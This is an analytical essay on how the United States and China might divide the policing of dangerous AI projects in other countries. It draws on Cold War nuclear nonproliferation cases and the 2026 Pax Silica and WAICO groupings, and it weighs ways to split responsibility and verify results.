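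Taiwan took longer. It had a Canadian research reactor that could produce plutonium, and in September 1976, under American pressure, it promised not to extract any. Its scientists later resumed the work in secret, and Washington had to intervene again in 1988. South Korea lapsed too, admitting in 2004 that its scientists had extracted a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. So a patron may have to keep watching for decades.

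Moscow controlled its allies' nuclear programs mainly through supply. It provided reactors and enriched fuel to East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Hungary, and it usually took the used fuel back, so they had little to extract plutonium from. None of the four built a bomb, but none is known to have seriously tried, and Moscow also kept troops in three of them, so it's hard to say how much the fuel rules contributed.

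Romania had other suppliers. It bought power reactors from Canada and a research reactor from the United States. In 1985 its scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium, which its post-communist government disclosed in 1992.

### Why Beijing did not stop North Korea

George W. Bush's administration hoped that Beijing would restrain North Korea much as Washington had restrained South Korea. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and that August Beijing began hosting talks among six countries, including the United States and both Koreas. Although China supplied most of North Korea's oil, North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006 and five more by 2017. Beijing voted for sanctions but never pressed hard enough to endanger the North Korean government, whose collapse might have sent refugees into China and brought American troops to its border.

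| Case | Did the patron want to stop it? | Main leverage | Client's alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Strongly | Troops, loans, nuclear technology | France for the plant, nobody for protection | Purchase cancelled |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Strongly | Arms, reactor fuel | Few | Stopped after a relapse |
| Soviet allies in Eastern Europe | Strongly | Troops, reactors, fuel | Few, except for Romania | No bombs |
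| North Korea, since 2003 | Yes, but it wanted a stable neighbour more | Oil, trade | Russia, especially since 2023 | Six tests |

China probably had at least as much economic leverage over North Korea as Washington had over South Korea, so the different results mainly reflect what each patron wanted. Washington's treatment of other friends supports this. It pressed Israel during the 1960s to let Americans visit the reactor at Dimona, but Nixon quietly accepted Israel's undeclared bomb in 1969. Washington also set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program when it needed Pakistan.

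The client's fears also matter. Park could give up the bomb and keep American protection, while North Korea's leaders wanted the bomb to deter the United States and had no patron they fully trusted. Russia has since made it easier for them to resist Beijing by buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine and signing a mutual defence treaty with them in June 2024.

### The American and Chinese groupings

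Neither power has an enforcement sphere for AI, but both have begun to gather partners. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the coalition had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June.

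The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration want to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to the State Department's account in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The technology includes software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state or group a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, power networks and data systems. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies and proposes five working groups, one of them on security.

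Most of this concerns keeping technology away from outsiders. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort to combat unauthorised transfer or misuse. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the coalition, called American security "inseparable from our technological edge" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. No signatory appears to have promised to limit its own AI projects, so Washington has partners but no common rule to enforce on them.

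Even the controls on outsiders are loose. The declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网 points out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("US and nine countries sign AI supply-chain security declaration, EU prepares to follow"). The coalition's most practical policing tool may be a planned system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it, but in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had received the money.

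China's grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is larger and has even less to do with enforcement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. Eight countries soon joined the 29 founders, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The 37 members include Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa.

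WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are training and access to AI, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations. It also promises to respect national sovereignty, so it would be poorly suited to closing a member's data centre.

Beijing would also have to defend spheres after condemning blocs. On 16 November its foreign ministry said that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) repeated the charge and accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain. An unannounced understanding, in which each government dealt with its own friends, might be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would also be harder to check.

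A country's membership in China's organisation also does not show which power could stop a project there. Washington's November rule on rented computing singles out five countries for their risk of chip diversion. Three of them (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) belong to the organisation, although many of the chips in their data centres are American. China exports models more easily than chips, but published models would give it little leverage. In those countries, Beijing would have to use trade, loans or diplomatic support instead.

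Each power could police the countries that its own companies supply with chips, since it can cut off replacements. But if Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, as Epoch AI expects, Washington would be responsible for about 96 per cent of the two companies' total, which Beijing would hardly accept as an equal division.

### Who would not fit?

The Gulf states are split between the two groupings and depend on both powers. The Emirates and Qatar signed the American declaration, while Oman and Iran belong to WAICO. The Emirates needs American chips and protection but also trades heavily with China. If Washington cut off an Emirati project, Beijing could gain a customer by supplying it. Dividing the work into spheres would therefore require both powers to promise not to rescue a client the other had cut off. Romania and North Korea suggest how much a second source of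 help can weaken a patron's influence.

Some governments have deliberately joined both sides. Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that Helberg said in June that Kazakhstan would join Pax Silica that week. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Allies may resist too, and Tao cites French criticism of Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

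India signed the declaration, but it is not a client state. It tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 despite American opposition, and it buys weapons from Russia. Washington could offer India chips and cooperation, but India would probably insist on policing its own companies. Beijing could not police India either, so both powers would have to rely on Indian enforcement.

Russia belongs to WAICO, but putting it in China's sphere would not give Beijing the power to coerce it. The two powers could still refuse to sell Russia chips for forbidden work. That would commit Beijing to part of a quarrel with Moscow, whereas under a division into spheres it could otherwise decide for itself whether to have that quarrel.

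Taiwan raises a different problem, because formally assigning it to the American sphere would imply a status that Beijing rejects. Washington could quietly take responsibility for policing Taiwan's AI without putting Taiwan on any list, as it did with Taiwan's nuclear program. But Beijing would then have no formal way to complain if Taiwan's AI work continued.

Dividing countries between the two powers would leave it less clear who is responsible for open-weight models, which have users everywhere. A Brazilian group running a Chinese model on American chips has ties to both powers, and closing its data centre would not remove the model from other computers. It would be clearer to make each government responsible for its own developers' releases, though this could not undo earlier ones. Criminal networks move between countries, so shared investigations would work better against them than a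 division by country.

Developers could also choose the more lenient sphere. Suppose Washington stops 90 per cent of forbidden projects in its sphere and Beijing stops 50 per cent. If five projects begin in each, three will survive on average. If all ten move to Beijing's sphere, an average of five will survive.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty that would create one system for all members. The team worries that even a few researchers who moved abroad could greatly strengthen a dangerous project. The draft's ban on assisting such work would also cover members' citizens abroad, and adding that ban to a system of separate spheres would create a useful overlap. If an American engineer joined a forbidden project in Pakistan, Beijing would be responsible for policing the project, but Washington could still prosecute the engineer.

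### Other divisions and what they would leave to verify

| Division | How it would work | What each power would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| By sphere | Each polices its own partners and clients | Whether the project stopped or moved |
| By function | Washington withholds chips, Beijing withholds models or minerals | Whether goods or model weights reached the offender another way |
| By type of offender | Police pursue criminals together, and each government controls its own companies abroad | Who owns a company, and whether a criminal group works for a state |
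| By parallel national rules | Each applies similar rules at home and to its exports | Whether officials apply the rules to clients |

If each power policed its own sphere, it could check the other's results without learning its methods. If Beijing named a suspicious data centre in the Gulf, Washington might have 30 days to close it or show that it was doing permitted work. China could then use satellites to look for signs that the cooling equipment had stopped. Satellite images could not show whether someone had moved the chips to another building, so the powers would also need a way to trace chips by serial number.

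Dividing the work by function would let each power use the leverage it already has. But withholding rare earths, the metals whose processing China dominates, would be a poor way to stop a particular AI project. Whoever runs the project buys finished chips, so China would have to pressure chipmakers and their suppliers, most of them in countries friendly to Washington. According to 凤凰网, the American coalition is also trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals, which would weaken China's leverage.

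Controlling models would suit Beijing's role better. Washington could easily see whether a Chinese company had published a forbidden model, but not whether it had privately sent the same file to a client. The burden would also be uneven, since Beijing would be restricting its own companies' most successful AI exports while Washington mainly restricted foreign buyers.

The two powers could divide cases by type of offender, which would build on existing police work. Officers could share evidence against a criminal group without deciding whose sphere it belonged to, and both sides could verify a successful arrest. Companies would be harder to police because a developer can hide behind a foreign subsidiary. State projects would be harder still, and this division gives neither government clear responsibility for them.

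Parallel national rules would require the least agreement. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thinks each country should make AI safer for its own reasons and treat any binding agreement as a bonus. He would probably consider a method worth sharing even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

Sheehan is writing about AI built in the United States and China, but the same approach could extend to third parties if both governments made exporters check who would use their chips and models. Each country would have reason to apply these checks to criminals who might attack it. But the approach would give Beijing no new reason to confront Russia, or Washington to confront an ally whose project strengthened the American side. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how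 the technology develops.
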